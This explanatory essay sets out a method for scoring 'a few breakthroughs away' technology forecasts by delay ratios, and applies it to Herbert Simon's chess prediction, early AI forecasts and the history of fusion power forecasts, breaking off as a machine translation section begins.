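# Claims that a technology is "a few breakthroughs away": the track record and how to weigh a new one

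## What the claim says and how to score it

A "few breakthroughs away" claim is a statement that a technology needs only a small number of further discoveries before it works, or that no basic obstacle remains. For example, in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) five to ten years away and guessed that it would take one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). AGI means AI that matches people across all or nearly all mental tasks. Scientists and company heads have made similar claims for decades about technologies including fusion power, machine translation, self-driving cars and gene therapy, and governments and investors have acted on them.

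The obvious way to judge a new claim of this kind is to see how earlier ones turned out. Scoring them fairly requires rules, because speakers seldom say exactly what they are promising and the best-known quotations have often changed in retelling.

### The parts of a claim

Hassabis's statement is unusually complete. It has a milestone, the event that would make the claim true, which here is the arrival of AGI. It has a count of missing breakthroughs, and he added that he meant ones on the level of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. It has a range of dates, which sets the claimed horizon, the number of years within which the speaker expects the milestone. It also has a condition, since he expected the breakthroughs to come on top of scaling, which means training ever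 larger models with more computing power. In other fields the usual condition is that somebody pays for the program.

Most historical claims are less specific than this. Typically the speaker gave little more than a date, or said that no basic obstacle remained and gave no date. Very few gave a count of breakthroughs. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, did so in a 1977 article quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), which traced many early AI forecasts back to their sources. He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. The figures were more or less a joke, but they correctly separate breakthroughs from money and effort. A breakthrough is a discovery or method that removes an obstacle which more money and effort on known methods would not remove. The Einsteins stand for breakthroughs,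 and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb, stands for money and effort. McCarthy also gave a time range of five to 500 years, so his forecast cannot be scored as late before 2477.

Speakers also revise their dates. By October 2026 Hassabis was saying AGI was two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. It makes sense to count a revision as a new claim and score the old one separately.

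### The scoring procedure

Scoring a claim takes four steps.

1. Find the original source, ideally the speaker's own text, and read the passage around the quotation.
2. Record the year of the statement, the speaker, the speaker's stake, the milestone, the claimed horizon and any conditions. The stake is whatever the speaker stood to gain if listeners believed the claim: a grant, a share price, the standing of a field. It does not alter the score, but it allows a later comparison between speakers who had something to sell and speakers who did not.
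3. Mark the claim on time if the milestone came within the claimed horizon, late if it came afterwards, and open if it has not come.
4. Divide the years the milestone took by the claimed horizon. The result is the delay ratio:

delay ratio = (year of milestone − year of claim) ÷ claimed horizon

A ratio of 1 means that the milestone arrived when the speaker said it would, and a ratio of 4 means that it took four times as long. A ratio is more useful than the number of years late because the same delay matters more for a short forecast than for a long one. Someone who promises a machine in one year and delivers it in five is four years late, and so is someone who promises it in 20 years and delivers it in 24. The ratios are 5 and 1.2, which fits the ordinary sense that the one-year promise was worthless and the 20-year promise nearly right. However, the ratio treats short forecasts harshly,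 since a fairly modest delay on a claim about next year can produce a very high ratio.

Where the speaker gave a range, the far end counts as the horizon, which is generous to the speaker. Hassabis therefore gets ten years. One year has passed since he spoke, so his delay ratio is at least 0.1, which is too early to be informative. For any open claim, only the minimum ratio is known, and it grows every year. Once it passes 1, the claim is overdue. Leaving open claims out of a tally would make the record look better than it is, because the longest delays are among them. A claim without a date gets no ratio, only a note of whether the milestone has come and how many years have passed.

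The choice of milestone can matter more than any of this. The common ones are a first demonstration, a first regular service or approved product, and wide use, and decades can separate them. Suppose a scientist says in 1990 that a new treatment will work within ten years. In 1998 one patient recovers in a trial, in 2010 a regulator approves the treatment, and by 2025 most people who need it can get it. The delay ratios are 0.8, 2 and 3.5, so the scientist was on time or badly late depending on what "work" meant. Scorers who are biased for or against the scientist will pick the milestone that suits them. The speaker's own words should decide the milestone if they are clear enough. Otherwise, the scorer has to give a ratio for each milestone and label each one.

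### A worked example: the computer chess champion

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave an address to the Operations Research Society of America. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its four predictions for the following ten years. A digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

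The chess prediction is easy to record. It was made in 1957 with a ten-year horizon, and the milestone was a demonstration, so nobody would have to sell or use the machine. Simon and Newell had a clear stake in it. They had been working on a chess program with their colleague Cliff Shaw since the mid-1950s, and the paper's subtitle presented their approach as the next advance in operations research, so they were recruiting the audience to a field they had helped to found.

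In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) discusses the match. The win came 39½ years after the talk, so the claim came true, but late. Dividing 39½ by ten gives a delay ratio of 3.95, or about 4.

Two things might upset that score. One is the condition about the rules, which looks like an escape clause: perhaps computers failed to become champion by 1967 only because nobody let them enter. They were in fact nowhere near good enough. David Levy, an International Master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him saying that until 1977 a formal match had seemed pointless, since the programs were too weak. He won the bet in 1978, against a program called CHESS 4.7. (As a specimen of a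 claim, the bet is hard to improve on: a named opponent, a ten-year limit and something to lose.)

It is also debatable whether the 1997 match counts. Crocker (1997), writing on a mailing list a few months later, thought it did not, because IBM had written Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and the machine would probably not have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship. No title was at stake, which supports his view. But Simon evidently cared about whether a machine could outplay the best human, and a stricter reading would only push the ratio above 4.

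Small changes of wording do more damage. The encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* has Simon predicting that a computer would beat "a grand master", which is a much easier thing to do than to beat the champion. Computers were defeating some of the top human players by the late 1980s, according to the Computer History Museum. At the other end, programs about as strong as Deep Blue were running on ordinary personal computers some ten years after the match. The same forecast can therefore score anywhere from 3 to 5:

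| Milestone | Reached | Years after the talk | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats some of the top players | late 1980s | about 30 | about 3 |
| A computer beats the world champion in a match | May 1997 | 39½ | 4 |
| Programs of similar strength run on ordinary personal computers | about 2007 | about 50 | about 5 |

Simon's own wording fits the middle row. Dates are also misreported. A colleague's recollection in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* puts the talk in 1956. Gobet (2001), in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, wrote that the milestone had taken 30 years instead of 10. It took 40, and the error probably arose because the milestone came 30 years after the deadline.

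Gobet also reports that Simon regarded the prediction as vindicated and the error as rather small. Whether a factor of 4 is small depends on how the forecast is used. Simon was right that a machine could eventually do it, and the colleague on the wiki, who remembers laughing at the forecast because he knew too much about chess, was wrong. But a ten-year budget based on the forecast would have run out three decades too early.

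Simon did not say how many breakthroughs were missing, and chess shows why such a count is hard to score even after the event. IBM credited its hardware, which suggests that no breakthroughs were missing and the field had only needed faster machines. In their part of the article, Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata disagreed. They estimated that Deep Blue had to consider an average of four or five continuations at each move. Its speed had doubled since it played Kasparov in 1996, but with that much branching, doubling the speed lets a program look ahead only about half of one player's move further. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a change in the quality of its play. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better evaluation of positions, and an ability to weigh pieces differently in different kinds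 of position. Gobet, however, remembers Simon as disappointed that brute force had been enough. Since Simon himself seems to have been of two minds about what had been missing, it is safer to score such forecasts on milestones and dates.

The music prediction, from the same talk, cannot be scored even that far, because Simon did not say which critics had to agree, how many of them, or how much value counts as "considerable." He mentioned that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already composing in the style of Palestrina's counterpoint, and that a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If one competent judge is enough, the prediction had practically come true before he made it, and the delay ratio is about 0. If critics must generally agree that a computer's music belongs beside good human music, the delay could be decades or more.

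Simon judged his own forecasts generously. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) cites a 1994 magazine interview in which Simon said that all his predictions had come true except the chess one, which was off by only a factor of 4. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. Such generosity is common. The essay *futurist predictions*, which scored a number of well-known forecasters, found that the poor ones often pick out a few forecasts that vaguely resemble what happened and use them to promote new ones. Simon did better than that, since his chess forecast was precise and he admitted the miss, but he is still the wrong person to score the other three.

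### From single scores to a base rate

One scored claim is very weak evidence about the next. Judging a new claim requires a reference class (the set of past cases it is compared with) and a base rate (the share of those cases that came true). The base rate is a starting estimate, which can move up or down depending on what is special about the new case.

Simon's four predictions form a tiny reference class that is hard to score. By his own count in 1994, three of the four had come true, a base rate of 75 percent. Under the ten-year deadline, chess is certainly a miss, and the other three depend on how the scorer interprets "important", "considerable" and "most", so the base rate could be anywhere from zero to 75 percent. Adding more claims of this sort would not help much. It would be better to choose claims with milestones that an outsider can check, and to report the share that came true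 on time separately from the share that came true at all, since the chess prediction came true late.

The class of past claims used for comparison can be narrow or wide. Levy (1997), who made the bet, used a narrow one. After the Deep Blue match, he reviewed two decades of forecasts about computer chess, worked out who had been almost right and by what margin, and compared the forecasts with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions a program examined per second and one from the yearly gain in playing strength. Cases in such a class resemble each other closely, but they are little help in judging a claim about a fusion reactor. A class covering all technologies has plenty of cases, but many are hardly comparable with the new claim. No choice is neutral, so a careful forecaster will try more than one class and see whether the result holds. Any class can also suffer from selection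 bias, which arises when some claims, such as famous failures, are more likely to be collected than others.

### Why the original source matters

In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. It quotes Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there will be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". This is one of the most quoted forecasts in the history of the field, but Minsky may never have made it.

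Muehlhauser collected the reasons to doubt the quotation. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, Minsky vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print, and Pamela McCorduck, another historian of the field, reports that he wrote a long rebuttal. In a later interview, Minsky said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described a machine that could roam the moon for months without instructions, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor.

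None of this proves that Minsky said nothing of the kind. It is unclear whether a copy of the rebuttal survives, and Muehlhauser could find no source from before 1981 for Minsky's later claim that he had agreed with McCarthy on a range of four to 400 years. Minsky also wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". So the optimism in the disputed quotation is more in character for him than the date it gives.

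A scorer, however, needs the date. Human-level AI still did not exist in 2000. At that checkpoint, the Life quotation, with its eight-year horizon, had a delay ratio of at least 3.75. The 1967 sentence had a ratio of at least 1.1, if a generation is about 30 years. The choice of quotation therefore determines whether the same man looks wildly wrong or only just overdue. The 1967 sentence is the better one to score because nobody disputes it.

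Simon's other famous forecast is genuine but misleading out of context. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing "any work that a man can do". In the full paragraph, which Muehlhauser reproduces, Simon says that people would keep the work in which they had the greatest comparative advantage: handling rough and irregular surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He was therefore not predicting that nobody would have a job by 1980, as the quotation alone suggests, and Muehlhauser doubts that he had human-level AI in mind.

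That doubt seems to go too far. Comparative advantage is an economic idea about who should do which job, even when one party is better at all of them. Langlois quotes Simon's illustration from an essay of the same year on whether machines would manage the corporation. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, a firm will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computer is faster at both jobs. In that essay Simon also expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years, and of matching the brain's problem-solving abilities within about ten, though he thought eyes, hands and legs would be harder. On balance he was making a very strong forecast about what machines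 would be able to do, but the context shows that he did not expect employers to put everyone out of work.

So what machines could not do in 1980 counts against Simon, but the fact that people still had jobs does not. In 2002, Langlois judged that computers were still far from duplicating human perception and movement, so the delay ratio was already at least 2.1. The website AGIRecord, in its entry *Herbert A. Simon*, omits the surrounding paragraph and lists the same sentence under 1965, the year of a later book, with a due date of 1985. On that dating, the ratio in 2002 would have been 1.85.

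## Fusion power

Forecasts about fusion power have been coming due since the late 1960s, and there is still no fusion power plant. Researchers joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Some of the forecasts deserve the joke, but others were careful and a few were right, and telling them apart takes a little physics.

### What a fusion reactor has to do

A fusion reactor would join light atomic nuclei to produce energy. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be very hot, around 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to collide often, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as the heating uses. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the American energy research agency ERDA, states the requirement as a product, nτ. This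 is the density n times the energy confinement time τ, and it must pass a threshold that depends on the temperature and the fuel. The threshold for a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, is at least ten times lower than for any other fuel, so most designs use that mixture. Researchers often multiply in the temperature as well, and *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Samuel Wurzel and Scott Hsu, 2025) plots the resulting "triple product" against the date on which each experiment reached it.

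Energy gain can mean two things. Fuel gain, written Q, is the fusion energy divided by the energy that went into heating the fuel. Plant gain is the electricity the plant could make divided by the electricity it draws. Plant gain is much harder to achieve, because lasers, magnets and heating systems need a lot of power and because much of the plant's heat is lost when it is converted to electricity. One machine has passed Q = 1 while drawing 80 times as much electricity as it could have generated.

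### The first forecasts

Homi Bhabha, the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, made an early prediction about fusion power in 1955, when he presided over a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. He cited the precedent of the first fission reactor, which Enrico Fermi had run less than 15 years earlier. Bhabha said there was "no basic scientific knowledge in our possession today" to show that controlled fusion was impossible. He called the technological problems formidable, but ventured that within two decades somebody would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". The International Atomic Energy Agency's history of the Geneva meetings, IAEA (2008), reprints the speech.

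This is almost purely a "no basic obstacle" claim, and the reasoning is thin. Nobody had shown either that fusion was impossible or how to do it.

The score depends on what counts as liberating fusion energy. In 1991 the Joint European Torus (JET), a large experiment in England, produced a peak of two megawatts of fusion power. If that is enough, the claim took 36 years to come true and the delay ratio is 1.8. But Bhabha added that the world's energy problem would then be solved forever, so he evidently meant a power supply. On that reading the claim is still open, with a ratio of at least 3.5. Bhabha kept to his deadline at the next Geneva conference, where, according to Modern Power Systems, he answered "Twenty minus two" when asked how much longer it would take.

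John Cockcroft, the Nobel prize winner who ran British nuclear research, was more careful. In early 1958 he told Time that fusion power "couldn't possibly be less than ten years" off and might take as long as 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. It is fair to use the far end of his range, which gives a deadline of 2008 and a ratio of at least 1.4 so far. That is one of the better scores from the period, though a range of ten to 50 years would not have helped anyone planning a power station. In September 1958 he agreed with Peter Thonemann, who led the main British experiment, that it might take ten years to reach the point where fusion energy equals the energy input, and at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. A machine first got more energy out of the fuel than it had put in during 2022, which makes the ratio for the first ten-year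 estimate 6.4. That machine used lasers, and no machine using magnets, as Thonemann and Cockcroft's did, has yet reached that point.

Cockcroft is better known for claiming that fusion was probably already happening. Thonemann's machine, ZETA, was a ring-shaped device at the Harwell laboratory that held deuterium at about five million degrees for a few thousandths of a second. In August 1957 it began to emit large numbers of neutrons, as it would if nuclei were fusing. ITER's *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy*, a history from the international project that is building a large reactor in France, describes the press conference that followed in January 1958. Cockcroft opened cautiously, saying that nobody had definitely proved where the neutrons came from. When four hundred reporters pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. The newspapers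 announced a British sun. Less than four months later, Harwell admitted that instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons.

One wrong forecast made with 90 percent confidence does not make somebody a bad forecaster, since one in ten such forecasts should be wrong. But Thonemann would not commit himself at the time, and Lyman Spitzer, who had founded the American magnetic fusion program, wrote in the same week that ZETA's results contradicted theory and that some unknown mechanism seemed to be at work. The press reported the 90 percent figure without these doubts.

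Amasa Bishop, who directed the American program, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", given "ingenuity, hard work, and a sprinkling of good luck". *When fusion was almost there* (Arnoux, 2014) dates the remark to the later 1950s, so its delay ratio is at least 3.4. In February 1968, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, a researcher promised full-scale development within five years and power within 30, a deadline that passed in 1998.

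| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon, far end | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955 | controlled release of fusion energy | 20 years | 1991, on a loose reading | 1.8 |
| Bhabha, 1955 | fusion as a power supply | 20 years | open | at least 3.5 |
| Bishop, late 1950s | full-scale power-producing device | 20 years | open | at least 3.4 |
| Cockcroft, early 1958 | practical fusion power | 50 years | open | at least 1.4 |
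| Thonemann and Cockcroft, September 1958 | fusion energy equals energy input | 10 years | 2022, with lasers | 6.4 |
| *Science News* report, 1968 | fusion power | 30 years | open | at least 1.9 |

The table leaves out the people who were right. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, told the 1958 conference that fusion could be done but that he did not believe it would be of practical importance in the twentieth century. He said that radiation would change the properties of the reactor's materials, and that this and other difficulties would probably make the energy too costly. The foreword to the IAEA booklet wrongly says he predicted fusion power before the century's end, although the booklet itself quotes his real words twice. General Electric was also right. A year after staging a loud fusion demonstration at the 1964 New York World's Fair, the company reviewed its own research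 and judged that an economically successful fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Some well-informed people were pessimistic from the start, but people quote the optimists, and any tally of famous claims has to allow for this selection bias.

Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the 1958 conference as a young man, later said that journalists insisted on a date for fusion power and would not accept "we don't know". Fusion scientists gave the usual answer of "20 years or more" because nobody could predict what would happen over so long a time. Looking back, he thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all, since researchers did not yet know which way of confining the plasma was best. If he is right about his colleagues, many of the 20-year forecasts were not real estimates of when fusion power would arrive.

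### Measuring the joke

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy*, tested whether fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 texts from 1985 to 2022, including journal articles, official reports and magazine pieces, and noted how far off each one put fusion. They separated estimates for a demonstration plant first sending power to the grid from estimates for the first commercial plant, and fitted lines and curves to each group.

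The fitted curve put the demonstration plant 19.3 years away three decades ago, 28.3 years away two decades ago, 27.8 years away one decade ago and 17.8 years away at the time of writing. The estimate peaked at 29.2 years in 2006, while the estimate for commercial plants peaked at 53 years in 2001. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong, "technically speaking", and that progress toward fusion is accelerating.

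The first half of that conclusion is right, but the second does not follow. When a forecast is on schedule, the expected wait shrinks by one year every year. The fitted values correspond to about 1992, 2002, 2012 and 2022. Adding each wait to its year gives expected dates for the plant of roughly 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by 19 years in the first decade and by about ten in the second, then stopped moving. If the joke were literally true, it would have kept slipping. Holding steady for ten years is a real improvement, but it means the forecast was on schedule, not ahead of it.

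The data also have problems. Takeda and colleagues counted jokes and quotations as forecasts. Of the 26 entries for commercial plants, about ten are versions of the joke that fusion is always decades away. One of them, coded as a forecast of 50 years, comes from a book written "to dispel the notion" that fusion is always 50 years away. Another is a 2018 mention of the "longstanding quip" in a book chapter that Takeda co-wrote. A 2005 article supplies two commercial entries, 70 years and 50 years, from what looks like the same remark. Elsewhere, the dataset records "at least 25 years" as 25. The forecasts for a demonstration plant include one for the first burning plasma, which is a physics experiment.

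Takeda and colleagues defend the coding by arguing that writers who repeat the joke choose the number, and that the number reflects their mood. The argument has some merit, since the number has changed over time: it was "25 or 30 years" in 1986, 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in the mid-2010s and 30 from 2018 on. The study seems to measure the mood of people who write about fusion reasonably well, but not the track record of their forecasts.

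The straight-line trends, which support the claim of steady progress over four decades, are not statistically significant. A trend at least that strong would turn up by chance about 21 percent of the time for the demonstration plant and 17 percent for the commercial one. The curved trends are significant (2 percent and 0.4 percent), so the rise and fall in the numbers is probably real. According to the results table, the expected wait shortened by about 0.25 years per year for the demonstration plant and 0.43 for the commercial one, though the figures are swapped in one sentence of the text and correct in the next. Both are well short of the full year per year by which the wait would shorten if the forecasts were on schedule.

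Two entries that the curve-fitting does not bring out may be the most telling. The 2005 edition of Garry McCracken and Peter Stott's popular book on fusion said that a power plant might be putting electricity into the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition repeated the sentence, including the 30 years.

### The funding reply

Fusion researchers usually blame the missed forecasts on underfunding. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research center, writes that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level", with budgets surging during the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when oil became cheap again.

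The best evidence for the reply is ERDA's 1976 plan. Its planners laid out five courses, which they called Logics, and tied each to a level of funding and effort rather than predicting a date.

| Course | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | research at an arbitrary level | might never come |
| II | growing, but progress waits for money | early 21st century |
| III | ample but reasonably limited | late 1990s (1998 in the reference case) |
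| IV | money only a secondary limit | early to mid-1990s |
| V | every reasonable request met at once | around 1990 |

The whole program would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The planners were writing during a boom, when annual funding rose from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976, according to the budget tables in *Starpower*, a study of American fusion policy.

Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning task force, describes what happened next in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). In 1980 Congress turned the plan into a law that called for a $20 billion, 20-year effort. The energy crisis was ending as President Carter signed it, and the government never carried it out. In 1990 an official committee set a new date of 2025, assuming that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Instead it fell to $244 million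 that year and $225 million the next. By about 2000 the program was as small as it had been at any time since the early 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The low point was possibly February 21, 1986, when 300 people gathered at the Livermore laboratory in California to dedicate a fusion machine that had taken nearly a decade and nearly $1 billion to build. The government shut it down the same day, before anyone had ever switched it on, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*.

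Dean and Paz-Soldan both have a stake in the argument, but the budget figures support them. The 1998 date depended on a condition that wasn't met, so it was never tested, and scoring it as a forecast with a delay ratio of at least 2.3 would be unfair. If anything, the plan holds up well, because the course closest to what happened is the one where a reactor "might never be built".

Lack of money cannot be the main reason that the hopes of the 1950s failed, however, because Bhabha, Cockcroft and Bishop attached no budget to their forecasts and the American budget rose nearly fivefold between 1955 and 1958. The main reason was physics. For about ten years after 1958, plasmas in nearly every type of ring-shaped machine leaked heat far faster than researchers had hoped.

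Funding also did not remove every later obstacle. In the early 1980s, when the well-funded machines of the previous decade began to heat their plasmas strongly, the leakage came back, which nobody had planned for. German researchers found a way around it in 1982, but funding had paid for the machine they used, so the distinction between funding and discovery is less sharp than it sounds.

The larger weakness of the funding reply is that anyone who predicts a date is also implicitly predicting the funding. Robert Conn's *Reflections on Fusion's History* (1999) argued that every major upturn and downturn in fusion funding followed some outside event, often a global one, and that scientific success alone had never produced a large and lasting increase. If so, forecasters should have expected uneven funding and allowed for it. The reply is a good defense of the claim that fusion power is possible,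 but it doesn't help someone who had to decide in 1976 whether to count on fusion electricity in 2000.

### Breakthroughs without a power plant

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), also at Livermore, helps test the reply that fusion was late for lack of funding, because it was well funded. It fires lasers at a small pellet of fuel, which implodes and burns before it can fly apart. Its budget came from the American nuclear weapons program, and Dean noted in 2004 that this side of fusion research had been considerably better funded than the magnetic side. He gave around 2010 as the target for igniting a pellet. The laboratory later aimed for 2012, missed that date, and reached ignition in December 2022, when a pellet gave off more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to it. Measured from Dean's account, the delay ratio is 3, similar to those of programs that were short of money.

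Ignition was a genuine breakthrough, and it brought a power plant only slightly closer. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, set out the remaining distance in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), which he updated in 2026. NIF's best shot, in April 2025, yielded 8.6 megajoules. Converted generously, that is five megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what the shot consumed. NIF is lucky to fire twice a day, whereas a power plant would need about ten shots a second, which is more than 400,000 times as many. When Holdren last looked, the pellets cost around $10,000 each, and a plant could afford a few cents. (NIF's sponsors wanted it for weapons research, so it is no failure on their terms.)

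Magnetic fusion had breakthroughs too. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported temperatures of about ten million degrees in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine, and a British team took its own laser instruments to Moscow and confirmed the result. Soviet reports had already described an early version in Geneva in 1958, when Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet program, said that none of the rival designs was decisively better than the others. So the field was arguably one breakthrough away from a workable magnetic machine in 1958, but nobody could have known that the tokamak was the right design.

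In 1982, German researchers found a remedy, the H-mode, a state in which a plasma with enough heating suddenly calms down and holds its heat much better. For over 40 years, researchers could use the H-mode but could not reliably predict how much heating it would take. In 2026, a team at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne published a model that predicts the amount, as Lee (2026) reported in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*.

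The triple product has doubled every 1.8 years since the tokamak appeared, according to the IAEA booklet, and fusion power in experiments rose 100-millionfold in the 20 years to 1995. Counting breakthroughs would still have been a poor way to predict when fusion would become a usable product, because each one exposed a problem that researchers had not been able to reach before.

### The position in late 2026

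Holdren's note is the most detailed case for doubt. Late in 2023 JET produced 69.3 megajoules of fusion energy over six seconds, an average of 11.6 megawatts, while the operators put 35 megawatts of heat into the plasma. That is a Q of about 0.33, or a third of breakeven by that measure, but the machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity. Four fifths of the fusion energy leaves as neutrons, and Holdren assumes that a plant could turn at most half of the neutrons' energy and about 90 percent of the rest into electricity. On those figures JET's fusion power would make roughly seven megawatts of electricity, which is short of true breakeven by a factor of about 70. A commercial plant would have to produce several times as much electricity as it used.

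The factor of 70 is correct for JET but somewhat overstates the problem for fusion in general. JET's copper magnets used a great deal of that electricity, and the superconducting magnets in newer designs use far less. Holdren's other points do not depend on JET. Neutrons weaken the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, so operators may have to replace parts often. Tritium hardly exists in nature, so the reactor must breed its own. Most of a plant's cost comes from building and maintaining it, so cheap fuel would not by itself make the power cheap. Teller raised the first and last of these points in 1958.

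Holdren says he would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050, though he admits that he has not followed the field closely since 2017. In 1989 a committee he chaired expected large-scale commercial use no earlier than 2015 and probably after 2030. In 1995 a presidential panel he led called a demonstration reactor by about 2025 and commercial plants by about 2040 a reasonable goal if the work was funded, the American Institute of Physics reported. Even one of the field's most careful judges has thus pushed the date back by about 20 years in 37 years. His 2050 date is still much earlier than the 2090s, the estimate from assuming that the remaining wait equals the time already spent, counting from Bhabha.

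Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has the strongest case of any fusion company. It has raised $4 billion, about 30 percent of all the money invested in the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Its tokamak, SPARC, should produce a Q above 10. The company then plans to build a power plant in Virginia, ARC, that would supply about 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s.

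Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) makes an unusual "few breakthroughs away" claim, because it argues that the breakthrough has already happened. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalls that outside plasma physicists thought the company's SPARC design would pass Q = 1, the threshold for net fusion energy, if the company could build the magnets, which use a new kind of superconductor. The first large-scale prototype worked in 2021, and the company has since tested 13 of the production magnets. The design also has room for error, since passing Q = 1 takes only a tenth of the gain it aims for, and the operators can try either H-mode or an ordinary plasma in a stronger field. In August 2026 the company expected to start SPARC within months.

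This is a company blog, but the argument is specific and an outsider will soon be able to check it. SPARC could plausibly pass Q = 1 within a few years. Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*, describes five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics, but these cannot show how the plant's materials will withstand years of neutrons or what its electricity will cost. If "early 2030s" means 2033, ARC is due in seven years. A delay ratio like Bishop's, which is 3.4 and still growing, would put the plant at about 2050, roughly the date Holdren bets on.

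Helion, a company near Seattle, promised more and sooner. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, and its bold dates helped it raise $1.5 billion. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) compares the company's recent statements with its older ones. In December 2025 Helion's website still said that its first plant, Orion, would produce electricity by 2028. The site now says that Orion will begin "initial operations" that year, without defining them. An executive told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and by November Helion was aiming for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Helion had also said that its prototype, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it consumes as soon as 2024.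 The goal for Polaris is now only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which any amount of recovered electricity would satisfy.

Helion says that "net electricity" was not well defined and caused confusion, but other developers use the term without difficulty. Physicists have also criticized the design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably would not. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and far more efficiently than older estimates allow.

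The Microsoft deal is therefore still an open claim, and the argument over its score will be about whether to use the contract or Helion's announcement. The contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, which a plant might do without delivering any useful power. In the summer of 2025, Helion announced that it would supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. A fair scorer should use the announcement, because that is what the public and investors heard. If full power comes at the end of 2030, as Helion now plans, the delay ratio for the full plant will be 1.4, which would be a very good result for fusion.

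## Machine translation

Unlike fusion power, machine translation has arrived, so we can measure how much later it came than early forecasters expected and identify the three or four breakthroughs that had been missing. The group that made the first famous forecast was working on none of them.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

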